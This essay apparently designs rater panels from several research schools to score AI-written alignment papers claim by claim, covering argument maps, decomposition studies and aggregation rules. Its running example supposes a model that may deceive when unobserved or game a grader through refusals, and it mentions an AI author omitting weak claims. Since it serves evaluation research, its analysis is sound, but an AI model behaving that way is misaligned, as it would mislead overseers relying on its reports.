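In words, every reasonable interpretation of U is also a reasonable interpretation of T, and T has at least one that U lacks. The operational version of C2 meets this condition only if "more honest" could reasonably mean fewer contradictions on these prompts. A theorist may say it couldn't, in which case the operational version is clearer but makes a different claim. The author can still publish it, but shouldn't use the panel's approval of it to support C2.

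*Subscripted terms* avoid that problem by keeping every sense. For disputes over what something is, Chalmers suggests banning the word, introducing a new term for each side's definition, and seeing what the parties still disagree about. The labels "answer-honest", "belief-honest" and "goal-honest" are terms of this kind. In the example of false disagreement, separate votes on each term would show that the schools gave identical answers. The main drawback is the need for extra votes, as with rating every reading of an ambiguous sentence.

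*A glossary for each school* takes less work, because somebody has to write it only once. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) examines a similar idea, Kuhn's metaphor of scientists on either side of a divide who recognise that they belong to different language communities and work to become translators. A glossary would help the people who write the claims. But if each school voted according to its own glossary, a high score would not show agreement, just as it would not if each school had a separate extractor. The entries also depend on one another, so defining "honest" may require entries for "belief" and "goal".

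The remaining option is to *ask what would follow*. After voting on C2, each rater could answer questions such as these:

- Would C2 be false if the model's internals had not changed?
- Would C2 be false if the model deceived people whenever it was sure that nobody would check?
- If C2 is true, should a developer monitor the model less closely?

Two raters who mean the same thing by "honest" could answer "Do you expect its internals to have changed?" differently because they make different predictions. "Would C2 be false if they hadn't?" is closer to a question about what the rater means. It won't separate meaning from theory perfectly, and some raters won't have a ready answer. Naess noted that people may not fully know what they meant by their own words. Offering the answer "I hadn't considered that" would be better than forcing raters to invent a meaning after they have voted.

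These questions seem to be the best way to detect the problem, and subscripted terms seem to be the best way to fix it. With 20 raters in each of three schools, three questions would add 180 answers per claim, so the designer should ask them only about a sample of claims and about words already known to cause misunderstandings. If endorsers from different schools give different answers, the extractor could return the claim to the author and ask which property the author meant.

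### Do operational definitions favour the empirical school?

An interpretability researcher or a theorist could object that operational definitions settle the argument in advance in the empirical school's favor. The easiest tests to run are of current models' answers. If "honest" comes to mean "does well on those tests", the empirical school's idea of progress becomes the official one, and the other schools can no longer use the word to explain what the tests miss.

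The objection holds for any scheme that accepts only measures available today. But an operational definition doesn't have to be about a model's answers. An interpretability researcher could specify a probe result, and evidence that the probe works on models trained to fool it. A theorist could specify behaviour in conditions that nobody can yet create safely: "A far more capable model trained in this way would not deceive its developers even if it could do so without being caught." Nobody can test this statement now, so it is operational only in a loose sense, but it describes what would count against the claim, and raters can judge how likely it is to be true.

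The designer should also keep the measurement separate from the conclusion that somebody draws from it. Instead of redefining C2, the author could make two claims:

> "On held-out prompts, the model less often contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally."
>
> "This is good evidence that the model would stay honest when nobody could check its answers."

All the schools could endorse the measurement if the data are sound. An empirical researcher might also endorse the second claim, while a theorist might reject it because the test never gave the model a convincing chance to deceive people unobserved. The theorist's low score would reflect the theory school's actual objection, and the author could respond by designing a better test.

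## What is lost when an argument is cut into separate claims?

Separating a measurement from the conclusion that somebody draws from it makes both easier to judge, but a list of the two leaves out the step between them. The author of the invented text does more than make three claims. The words "This shows that" and "therefore" also assert that one claim is a reason to believe the next. An assertion of this kind is an *inference link*, and the text contains two:

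- **L1:** C1 supports C2. The fall in deceptive answers is a reason to think that the model became more honest.
- **L2:** C2 supports C3. The gain in honesty is a reason to think that the method can help to align more capable systems.

A flat list of C1, C2 and C3 leaves out both links, so raters don't vote on them and can endorse every claim while thinking the argument is bad. Suppose an earlier study of the model's internals has already convinced all three schools that this model became more honest. In each school, 90% of raters endorse C1 and 80% endorse each of C2 and C3, so a plain average gives the text about 83%. Most of these raters may also think the test prompts were too similar to the training examples to show anything about honesty. They believe C2 because of the earlier study and would reject L1 if asked. The high reward would encourage the author to rely on the same weak test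 next time, when there may be no other study to support the conclusion.

The list doesn't even record which claim is the conclusion. An argument that ran in reverse, from C3 to C2 to C1, would produce the same three claims and the same score. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) defines an argument as a pair (Φ, φ), where Φ is a set of premises and φ is a conclusion that follows from them. A flat list puts Φ and φ together without marking which claim is φ.

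### True facts, false paragraph

Fact-checking has the same weakness. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models five retrieved passages about each name and asked for a biography. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but the one who died in 1970 was a different man, from American football. Wikipedia supports each fact in the biography, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

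Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. It then checks each group against a single person's page. Human annotators scored 100 paragraphs from each of three models both ways:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

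Llama came out ahead of Tulu on the old measure and behind it on the new one. All three models are long out of date, but newer models would not remove the flaw in the scoring method. A research text could mix up models the way the biography mixed up people. Its author might test a small model's answers, examine a larger one's internals, and then write about "the model" as if there were only one. Naming the model in every claim would prevent most such errors.

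Grouping the facts doesn't test the reasoning, though. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. They point out that neither their measure nor earlier ones would catch this error.

*The Warrant Gap* does test one kind of link, the one between a fact-checker's verdict and the passage it cites. A second model judges whether the cited passage entails the claim. Across three small open models and four datasets, between 29.7% and 68.7% of "supports" verdicts passed this test under ordinary prompting. The lowest share came from a Llama model that had 67.4% accuracy on the same dataset. In one example, the verdict was correct but the cited passage was about a different date.

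These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. They count incorrect "supports" verdicts as well as correct ones, and the test is strict. On two datasets with human-selected evidence, it accepted only about 59% of the cases that humans had labeled as supported. Entailment is also the wrong standard for most alignment research. C1 doesn't entail C2, and no test result could, so a panel has to ask whether C1 is a good reason to believe C2.

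### Mapping the argument

An *argument map* shows claims joined by links of support and attack. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, describe two ways several premises can support one conclusion. *Independent* (or convergent) premises each give a separate reason, while *linked* premises support the conclusion only in combination. If the invented text also reported a probe of the model's internals, that result and C1 would be independent premises for C2. A rater who distrusted probes could still accept C2 because of C1. But C1 and the assumption that the grader recognises deception are linked. If the grader can't recognise it, the fall from 40% to 12% is no reason to accept C2.

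The invented text never mentions that assumption. Arguments usually leave some premises unstated, because the author thinks they are obvious or would rather not draw attention to them. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised a set of argument roles that helps to find them. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains the roles with an argument for protected bike lanes. The table shows that argument beside the step from C1 to C2.

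| Role | Bike lanes | From C1 to C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim:** what the author wants to establish | The city should add protected bike lanes. | The model became more honest. |
| **Grounds:** the evidence | Streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries. | Fine-tuning cut deceptive answers on held-out prompts from 40% to 12%. |
| **Warrant:** the rule that makes the evidence relevant | Safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. | Fewer deceptive answers indicate a more honest model. |
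| **Backing:** support for the warrant | Transport safety studies | Earlier models that did well on such tests were also honest in use. |
| **Qualifier:** a limit on the claim | Especially on busy urban routes | At least on prompts of this kind |
| **Rebuttal:** when the claim may fail | Where losing a traffic lane would block emergency vehicles | If the model can tell that somebody is testing it |

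The author of the invented text supplies only the claim and the grounds. The warrant, "Fewer deceptive answers indicate a more honest model", is the most important missing premise. It can be labelled U1, for "unstated". L2 needs a similar premise, U2: "A gain in honesty in this model is a sign that the method will help with more capable ones." In words, the map looks like this:

> C1 and U1 together support C2 (link L1).
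>
> C2 and U2 together support C3 (link L2).

U1 is a general rule, and L1 is about this particular case, so a rater can accept one without the other. A rater might agree that fewer deceptive answers usually indicate honesty but reject L1 because the training examples resembled these test prompts too closely.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished an attack on a conclusion from an *undercut*, which attacks the step from the premise to the conclusion. Pirozelli and colleagues use the argument "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." Someone who objects that the sprinkler ran overnight is arguing that the wet lawn is no longer a good reason to think it rained, while accepting that the lawn is wet and not denying that it rained. Someone who shows a weather record with no rain attacks the conclusion, and someone who says the lawn is dry attacks the premise.

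The invented text is open to all three objections:

- **Against C1:** The grader mislabelled many of the answers.
- **Against C2:** A reliable probe shows that the model now says more things that it represents as false.
- **Against L1:** The model learned to refuse difficult questions, and the grader counts a refusal as "not deceptive".

A rater who raises the point about refusals may have no opinion on whether the model became more honest. On a flat list, this rater has to either guess whether C2 is true or reject it, and a rejection looks the same as one from the rater with the probe result. The author needs to tell the two apart, because the objection about refusals calls for a new analysis of the answers the model did give, while the probe result is a reason to withdraw C2.

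The map also shows where the schools disagree. Interpretability researchers would mostly object to L1, because they doubt that answers reveal enough about internals. Many theorists might accept C2 and L1 in a loose sense and object only to L2. If both groups reject C3, their votes on C3 alone would look identical.

A medical example from Vink and colleagues resembles L2. A researcher uses their software to examine whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The software finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice. In a trial with patients, tumours responded in 27.7% of those who received the drug with an existing treatment and in 36.0% of those who received the existing treatment alone. The favourable case depended on a premise that none of the papers stated, that results in mice carry over to people. The example shows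 that many sound findings can depend on one undefended premise, but the software's designers wrote it as a demonstration, so it isn't evidence that other users would notice the missing premise.

### Why a link can't be one more premise

A designer might hope to keep the flat list and simply add another claim to it: "If C1 is true, then C2 is true." Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, described what goes wrong in a short dialogue of 1895. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

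- **A:** Any two things that both equal a third thing also equal one another.
- **B:** Two particular sides of a triangle both equal some third thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise replies that he doesn't yet accept the statement "If A and B are true, Z must be true." He agrees to grant it if Achilles writes it down as another premise. The Tortoise then asks why he must accept Z if he accepts all three premises. Achilles has to add a further premise stating that he must, then another. Months later his notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise expects "several millions more to come".

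According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to the piece in Carroll's lifetime, but philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* explains the usual lesson, that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as assumptions. However many premises a list contains, a person still has to infer the conclusion from them.

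The regress would defeat a panel that had to make its raters accept C2, but a panel only has to record where they stop agreeing. Carroll describes the two kinds of rater it should expect: some accept that Z follows from A and B but don't accept A and B, while others accept A and B but not that Z follows. A panel can tell them apart if its ballot has separate questions about the links.

Another defect of the added conditional is that it can be true even when its two parts are unrelated. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Tokyo has about 14 million people, so "If Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, then Tokyo has about 14 million people" counts as true. Adding that conditional to the two facts turns Chiang and Lee's nonsense sentence into a valid argument with true premises.

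Probabilities show the same thing for L1. Suppose a rater is 90% sure of C1 and 80% sure of C2, but thinks that the test reveals nothing about honesty. For this rater,

> P(C2 | C1) = P(C2) = 0.8

so C1 gives C2 no support at all. But the conditional fails only if C1 is true and C2 is false, so its probability is

> 1 − P(C1 and not C2) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82

The rater should therefore think the conditional is probably true, even though L1 is false. The ballot should instead ask whether C1 makes C2 more likely, and by how much. The amount matters because the author wrote "shows", which is much stronger than "supports". If the test raised a rater's confidence in C2 from 50% to 60%, that rater could endorse L1 and still object to "shows". An extractor that turns every "shows" and "suggests" into "supports" loses this difference, just as it can lose a hedge inside a claim.

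### How well do models rebuild arguments?

Somebody has to find the links before raters can vote on them. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that does this in stages by prompting a language model. The model lists the statements that belong to the argument and picks out the main conclusion. It then looks for the statements that directly support or attack that conclusion, and repeats the search for each of those until it has placed every statement. The system also sorts premises into linked and independent, adds unstated premises and looks for undercuts.

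They tested the system on 42 short arguments that a textbook author had already mapped. It found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time and got 80.6% of the links right, excluding arguments where its map and the textbook's shared fewer than two statements. Two annotators gave its handling of unstated premises, undercuts and linked premises average ratings between 2.85 and 2.90 out of 3. These results are encouraging, but textbook authors choose examples for their clear structure, and only eight of the 42 arguments contained an undercut.

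Results on two standard datasets were much weaker. The F1 scores below combine the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of real links found. A perfect score is 100.

| Texts | System finds the statements itself | System receives the correct statements | Earlier trained system, finding the statements itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 20.8 | 51.5 | 39.7 |
| Student essays | 0.4 | 22.9 | 55.7 |

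The near-zero score comes largely from a rule that counts a statement only if it matches the annotators' wording exactly. A panel would already have a list of claims, so the middle column is the better guide. Even there, the system did poorly on the essays, which are longer than the abstracts but much shorter than research papers. GPT-5 was the newest model in these tests, and current models may do better.

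Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed that the maps varied considerably between runs. They suggest generating several and selecting the most coherent. That would be a mistake when the map is used to set a reward, because the most coherent map may represent a better argument than the one the author made.

In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) aimed for a stricter result, a list of premises from which the conclusion follows logically. Their program has a model write out the premises and conclusion and translate them into logical formulas. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows and removes premises it doesn't depend on. The model then translates the formulas back into English and judges whether the reconstruction is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If the reconstruction fails a check, the model tries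 again.

Ryu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspapers and other sources, more than half of them written by language models. The arguments had an average of 8.15 premises, and about 41% of the premises were unstated. Every reconstruction from their program was logically valid, compared with 80.8% of those from GPT-5.2 when it was prompted only to reason at length. But a judge that compared the two for faithfulness to the original chose GPT-5.2's version 48.8% of the time, so the program had almost no advantage on faithfulness. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it was right in 89.5% of the comparisons that people checked.

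Perfect validity is less impressive than it sounds, because the program adds a premise to arguments that aren't deductive: "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This conditional, which the Tortoise asked Achilles to write down, can make any argument valid. For the invented text, it would move the whole dispute over L1 into a premise that the author never wrote.

The reconstructions did prove useful for training. Ryu and colleagues trained small Qwen models on them, then on seven tasks that involve judging or completing arguments. Compared with several other kinds of preparation, including training on the unanalysed arguments alone, this gave the best result on six tasks and the second best on the other. The smaller model's score on a legal reasoning task rose from 47.2 without any preparation to 58.5, while its accuracy at picking the more convincing of two arguments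 hardly changed (92.4% to 92.8%). Practice at reconstruction could therefore help to train an extractor. But an extractor for a panel would also need to represent bad arguments faithfully, and including fallacious arguments in the training data made the results worse, probably because the test arguments contained few fallacies.

### More votes, disputed maps and partisan premises

Adding the links L1 and L2 to the three claims makes five items, and adding the unstated premises U1 and U2 makes seven. With 20 raters in each of three schools, the number of votes rises from 180 to 300, then to 420. The number of links is manageable if raters judge only the ones the author asserts. A text with 20 claims has 20 × 19 = 380 possible links from one claim to another, but only 19 if every claim except the final conclusion supports one other. Unstated premises are harder to limit. An argument would add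 about three, at the average that Ryu and colleagues found.

People may also disagree about the map. "Therefore" in the invented text could mean that C3 follows from C2, or that it follows from C1 and C2 together. An empirical researcher might think C1 supports C3 directly, since a method that reduces deception is useful whatever "honest" means. If the extractor records only the link from C2, raters may reject a step the author never intended. The author is the best one to ask, and an AI author could submit a list of its links with the text. Someone would still have to check that the list matches the text, or raters would score a different argument from the one readers see.

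The most serious risk is that the extractor favours a school through the premises it supplies. Asked what the step from C1 to C2 takes for granted, each school might name something different:

| School | Unstated premise |
|---|---|
| Empirical | The held-out prompts are typical of normal use. |
| Interpretability | The model's better answers reflect a change in its internals. |
| Theory | The model would answer in the same way if nobody could check. |

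The argument looks reasonable if the extractor writes the empirical school's premise, but if it writes the theory school's, the author seems to have assumed something that many raters doubt. The strength of the premise also matters. Raters would easily accept "Fewer deceptive answers are some evidence of honesty", but "Any model that gives fewer deceptive answers is more honest" is false, because a model that refuses every question gives fewer deceptive answers without being more honest. Ryu and colleagues found that an earlier program produced overgeneralised premises like this one and tended to turn inductive arguments into deductive ones. An extractor with the same habits would make careful authors seem to claim more than they did.

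As a useful safeguard, Vink and colleagues' software adds a premise proposed by the language model to the user's map only after a person accepts it. The four professionals they interviewed were willing to let a model retrieve and organise material but wanted to make the judgements themselves. One, a data analyst, worried about losing control by handing over the process, because working through the documents was also a way to understand them. Four people in guided demonstrations are too few to generalise from, but raters who receive a finished map could have the same problem. They might judge each link without noticing that an important one is missing.

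It therefore seems best to put the stated links on the ballot and leave the unstated premises off it at first. Raters would judge L1 by supposing C1 is true and asking how much that would raise their confidence in C2. Anyone who rejected the link would write one line stating the premise it depends on. If several theorists wrote "The model would answer in the same way if nobody could check", the author would see that premise in their words instead of the extractor's. The author could then defend it as a new claim, run a test that doesn't depend on it, or replace "This shows that" with something weaker. The voting rule determines how much a rejected link should lower the document score, and it also has to handle a panel that endorses C1 and L1 but rejects C2.

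## Do raters judge better claim by claim than on the whole text?

Judging every claim and link takes far more work than judging the whole text, so it is worth doing only if the judgments are better. Better could mean that raters agree more or that they are right more often. The evidence from human raters is mostly about agreement.

### Human raters

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared whole-text and clause-by-clause rating on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three freelancers with relevant experience rated how faithful each summary was to its source. Under the first method, they gave the summary a single mark; under the second, they marked each clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. On a 100-point scale, raters' scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0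 points with single marks and 7.8 with clause marks. Both methods ranked the systems that wrote the summaries in the same order, which suggests that the single marks were noisier but not biased.

Some of this improvement comes from averaging. A summary of this length has perhaps 20 clauses. If raters approved each clause at random with a probability of 80%, the standard deviation of their scores would be

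> √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 points, which is close to the 7.8 that Krishna and colleagues measured. Raters can therefore give similar totals while disagreeing about which clauses are wrong. A training reward needs them to agree on the individual clauses.

Krishna and colleagues ran another test that is more informative about single clauses. They put a wrong name or a negation into 50 clauses and mixed these with 50 sound ones. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly, and their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a wrong name is much easier to spot than a weak step from C1 to C2. The raters could also settle any doubt by checking the source, which is possible for C1 but not for C3.

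### Why the results for model judges conflict

Researchers have more often tested splitting with language models as judges, and their results conflict. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting sentences into facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy at checking them against documents, but made the checking cost two to four times as much. Newer, stronger models may benefit even less from having the sentences split for them.

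*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* explains such results by the evidence that comes with each subclaim. Its data are 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 subclaims. PhD students labelled each subclaim and marked the passages in news articles that supported their label. A Qwen model then judged whether the rumours were true, with these results on a scale where 1 is perfect:

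| What the model received | Score (F1) |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its articles | 0.56 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each followed by all the articles | 0.59 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own passages | 0.63 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own passages | 0.55 |

The correct labels revealed much of the answer, so 0.63 is more of an upper limit than a realistic result. With labels the model predicted itself, the score was 0.60 when each subclaim came with its own passages and 0.43 when it came with all the articles. The paper also cites *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu et al., 2024), which had already identified how claims are split and how evidence is paired with subclaims as deciding factors.

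Raters on a panel could get the evaluation records with C1 and any result from a probe of the model's internals with C2. C3's only evidence is the rest of the paper, so separating it probably helps raters least.

The quality of the split matters too. *CREDENCE* compares a Qwen model's accuracy on unsplit claims, on claims split by its own method, and on claims split with a FActScore-style prompt:

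| Dataset | Unsplit | CREDENCE | FActScore-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

I would heavily discount the large gain on SciFact, though it looks promising for research texts. The paper counts 64 supported and 124 refuted claims in that dataset, so a judge that always answered "refuted" would score 66%, well above the 54.1% for unsplit claims. The paper also contradicts itself about how it combined the verdicts on subclaims. One passage describes a majority vote, while another says that a single refuted subclaim refuted the whole claim. The stricter rule would produce more "refuted" verdicts, which could raise accuracy on this dataset even if splitting claims didn't improve the model's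 judgment.

Performance on CovidFact dropped by almost 20 points with the FActScore-style prompt. *CREDENCE* attributes such losses to splitting too finely and dropping qualifications. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* describes the opposite mistake, in which a model treated a claim with several parts as one unit and accepted it when the evidence supported only some of those parts.

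Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, ran a more controlled comparison, with the same judges, the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions. The judges compared an answer with a reference text and labelled it supported, partially supported or unsupported. In one dataset, ASQA, half the answers were accurate but left out about half of the reference's content. All four judges did worse on ASQA when they split the answer into claims than when they judged it whole. GPT-4.1, for example, labelled 56.5% of the answers correctly when it split them and 72.0% when it judged them whole. It labelled 93.3% correctly when it instead split the reference and looked for each piece in the answer.

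On TruthfulQA, where most wrong answers are common misconceptions, judging answers claim by claim worked at least as well as judging them whole. This makes sense, because checking claims one at a time can expose false claims but not missing ones.

These results depend on whether an omission should count as a fault. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that were correct but incomplete. Each judge agreed with those labels more often when it scored claim by claim than when it scored the whole answer, but only by one or two answers. Comparisons with experts are also inconclusive. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on language models that covers legal question answering, a whole-answer judge had correlations of 0.35 and 0.37 with the ratings of four legal experts, and a claim-level judge had 0.38 and 0.31.

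An alignment paper can mislead by omission, for instance by not mentioning a failed run or a missing control. Raters who see only C1, C2 and C3 have nowhere to record this, even if the extractor covered everything the author wrote. The ballot should therefore include at least one question about the whole text: "Does the paper leave out anything that would change your votes?" Zhang's results with split references suggest that each school could also list, before seeing the paper, what a study of this kind ought to report. Raters could then check the paper against the list. A theorist's list might include a test that gave the model good evidence that it was not being monitored.

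### The rating form

A plain yes-or-no ballot forces raters to treat very different problems as the same answer. Four options would separate the main ones:

| Answer | When to choose it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorse** | The claim is probably true, and there is enough evidence to assert it. | Counts for the claim |
| **Reject** | The claim is probably false, or there isn't enough evidence to assert it. | Counts against the claim |
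| **Unclear** | The rater can't tell what the claim states. | Sends the claim back if enough raters choose it |
| **Outside my competence** | The rater understands the claim but lacks the knowledge to judge it. | Leaves the rater out for this claim |

"Unclear" should not count as rejection, because training would then push the author to drop or weaken a claim that might only need rewording. Suppose that of 20 theorists, 10 endorse C3, 2 reject it, 6 find it unclear and 2 lack the competence to judge it. Counting the six "unclear" answers as rejections would make the endorsement share 10/18, or about 56%, even though only 2 theorists rejected the claim.

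Ignoring those six answers would raise the share to 10/12, or 83%. That would reward vague writing, as would leaving ambiguous sentences off the ballot. It seems better to withhold the score and return the claim to its author when, say, a fifth or more of any school's raters choose "unclear".

*The Alignment Bottleneck* offers some weak support for letting judges abstain. In one test, a small network was worse than the Qwen model at judging subclaims (0.46 against 0.57), yet its labels led to almost the same final score on the rumours (0.58 against 0.60). The paper attributes this to the network answering "unverified" more often, for 35% of subclaims against Qwen's 16%. The final scores varied a lot between runs, so this explanation is plausible but not well established.

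The "Outside my competence" option also needs a safeguard. If four of a school's five raters choose it, the fifth alone decides the school's verdict. The designer should set a minimum number of votes per school and recruit a specialist when a claim gets fewer.

Raters should also not know who wrote the paper, or whether the author was a person or an AI. A theorist might otherwise distrust a claim because it came from a laboratory known for empirical work. Even without a name, style and choice of topic can reveal the author. The designer could ask raters to guess the author after they vote, then check whether people with different guesses voted differently. Hidden authorship also matters if a model replaces the raters, because some studies found that language models can recognise their own writing and prefer it.

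The order of the claims could affect the votes too. Krishna and colleagues' raters spent a median of 41.4 seconds per clause overall but 115.6 seconds on each of the first five clauses of a summary, probably because they were still learning the material. If every rater started with C1, the opening claims would always get the most time. A fully random order would avoid this but make an argument hard to follow. A reasonable compromise is to keep each section's claims in order and have raters start at different sections.

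Raters also need the full text. Krishna and colleagues found that highlighting relevant passages in the source hardly changed accuracy or the overall time per clause, and almost all the five raters they questioned said that reading the whole source was necessary. But an alignment paper also contains its author's case for the conclusions, and a persuasive discussion section could sway the votes. Raters could therefore vote after reading the methods and results, then read the rest and revise their votes if they wished. The designer would keep both sets of votes, since a large shift might come from a good argument or merely from confident prose.

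### How many judgements a paper needs

Rating every fact in a paper would be impractical. One set of FActScore biographies averaged 34.7 facts in 154.5 words. At that rate, a paper of 8,000 words would contain

> 8,000 × 34.7 / 154.5 ≈ 1,800 claims

Five raters from each of three schools would make about 27,000 judgements in total. The table assumes 41.4 seconds for each, but disputed research claims probably take longer.

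| What the panel rates | Claims | Judgements by 15 raters | Time per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact | 1,800 | 27,000 | 21 hours |
| One claim per 20-word sentence | 400 | 6,000 | 4.6 hours |
| A random sample | 100 | 1,500 | 1.2 hours |
| Central claims only | 30 | 450 | 21 minutes |

These times exclude reading the paper, which takes at least half an hour. With fewer than about 50 claims, reading would take longer than voting, so there is little point in making the list much shorter than 30.

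Random sampling works well for estimating an average. Krishna and colleagues found that rating half of the clauses produced similar rankings of summaries to rating all of them, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. On the biomedical summaries, rating 30% of the clauses or fewer gave less consistent scores than a single mark for the whole summary. Those samples contained only a handful of clauses, so this matters less for a long paper. If claim scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, a random sample of 100 claims estimates their average with a standard error of about 3 points.

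But a sample can easily miss the claim that matters most. If C3 is one of 1,800 claims, a random sample of 100 has less than a 6% chance of including it. Krishna and colleagues also gave each rater a different sample, which improved accuracy in their study. A panel should be more careful about varying the samples, because the cross-school score requires votes from every school on the same claim.

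*Selecting central claims* makes sure that raters vote on C3. Each school could nominate ten claims, starting from the paper's main conclusion and working back through the argument. The author shouldn't choose, since it could leave out its weakest claims. A fixed quota seems more useful than importance labels, because nearly everything can end up labelled important. I would add 30 randomly chosen claims to the 30 nominated ones, so that the author has a reason to be careful with the rest of the paper. That makes 900 judgements, or about 40 minutes of voting per rater, and the designer should report the two groups' scores separately.

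### Leaving the numbers to software

Some claims don't need a panel. For example, someone can check the records to see whether the 12% in C1 came from the experiment the paper describes, and the schools have no reason to disagree about it.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in papers by nine AI agents, using the files each agent had produced. They labelled 256 numbers by hand, of which 211 were results and the rest were settings or extraction errors. The files didn't support 53 of the 211 results. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number appeared in the files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for each number would therefore miss most of these errors.

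Their checking program works in three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words that label the entry (E), using the score |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|). More shared words give a higher score, and long, generic labels give a lower one.
3. It repeats the comparison with up to ten nearby false values. It certifies the number only if the real value scores at least 0.12 and beats all the false ones.

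One paper, for instance, reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and the program certified that number after finding 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the program didn't certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

Human labels confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified, or 92%. But the program certified only about 23% of all real results, and people could trace most of the numbers it didn't certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A person should therefore check uncertified numbers, and the author shouldn't lose reward just because a number is uncertified. The human labels weren't fully reliable either, since five labels changed when the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels.

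Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7 of the unsupported ones. Of the numbers that they hadn't used to tune any method, Claude and the program both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. A sensible arrangement would certify a number automatically when both accept it and send the rest to a person.

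The program alone saves less work than its precision might suggest. If 600 of a paper's 1,800 claims were numerical results, it would certify about 140 and leave 460. Giving those 460 to one technician instead of 15 researchers would save more work, since it would replace 6,900 judgements with 460. An AI author could make the technician's job easier by submitting the file and line each number came from.

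Tracing a number to its source doesn't show that the experiment was sound. For C1, software might confirm that the 12% came from the fine-tuned model's answers to the held-out prompts. It wouldn't show whether the grader had mistaken refusals for honest answers, so raters should still judge that.

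## How do the votes of several schools become one score?

One formula turns a panel's votes into a score for each claim, and a second combines those scores into one for the whole text. Changing either formula can change the result a great deal, even if every vote stays the same.

The table shows a new set of invented votes on the example text. It includes both readings of C3, one about the next generation of models (3a) and one about systems far beyond human ability (3b), and the links from C1 to C2 (L1) and from C2 to C3 (L2).

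| Item | Empirical | Theory | Interpretability | Lowest share | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| C2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3a | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3b | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| L1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| L2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Whole text | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

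### The lowest share and the product

The rules in the last two columns come from platforms for public discussion. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the goal of such platforms as mutual understanding and trust across divides. A panel would instead use these rules to grade research.

The cross-school score used so far is the *lowest endorsement share*. If a(s, G) is school G's endorsement share for claim s, then

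> score(s) = the smallest a(s, G) among all the schools G

Remesh, a platform for large online dialogues, ranks statements this way. The rule is easy to explain, and no majority can outvote a small school. But the score depends only on the least favourable school, so C2 would still score 0.20 if every interpretability researcher endorsed it.

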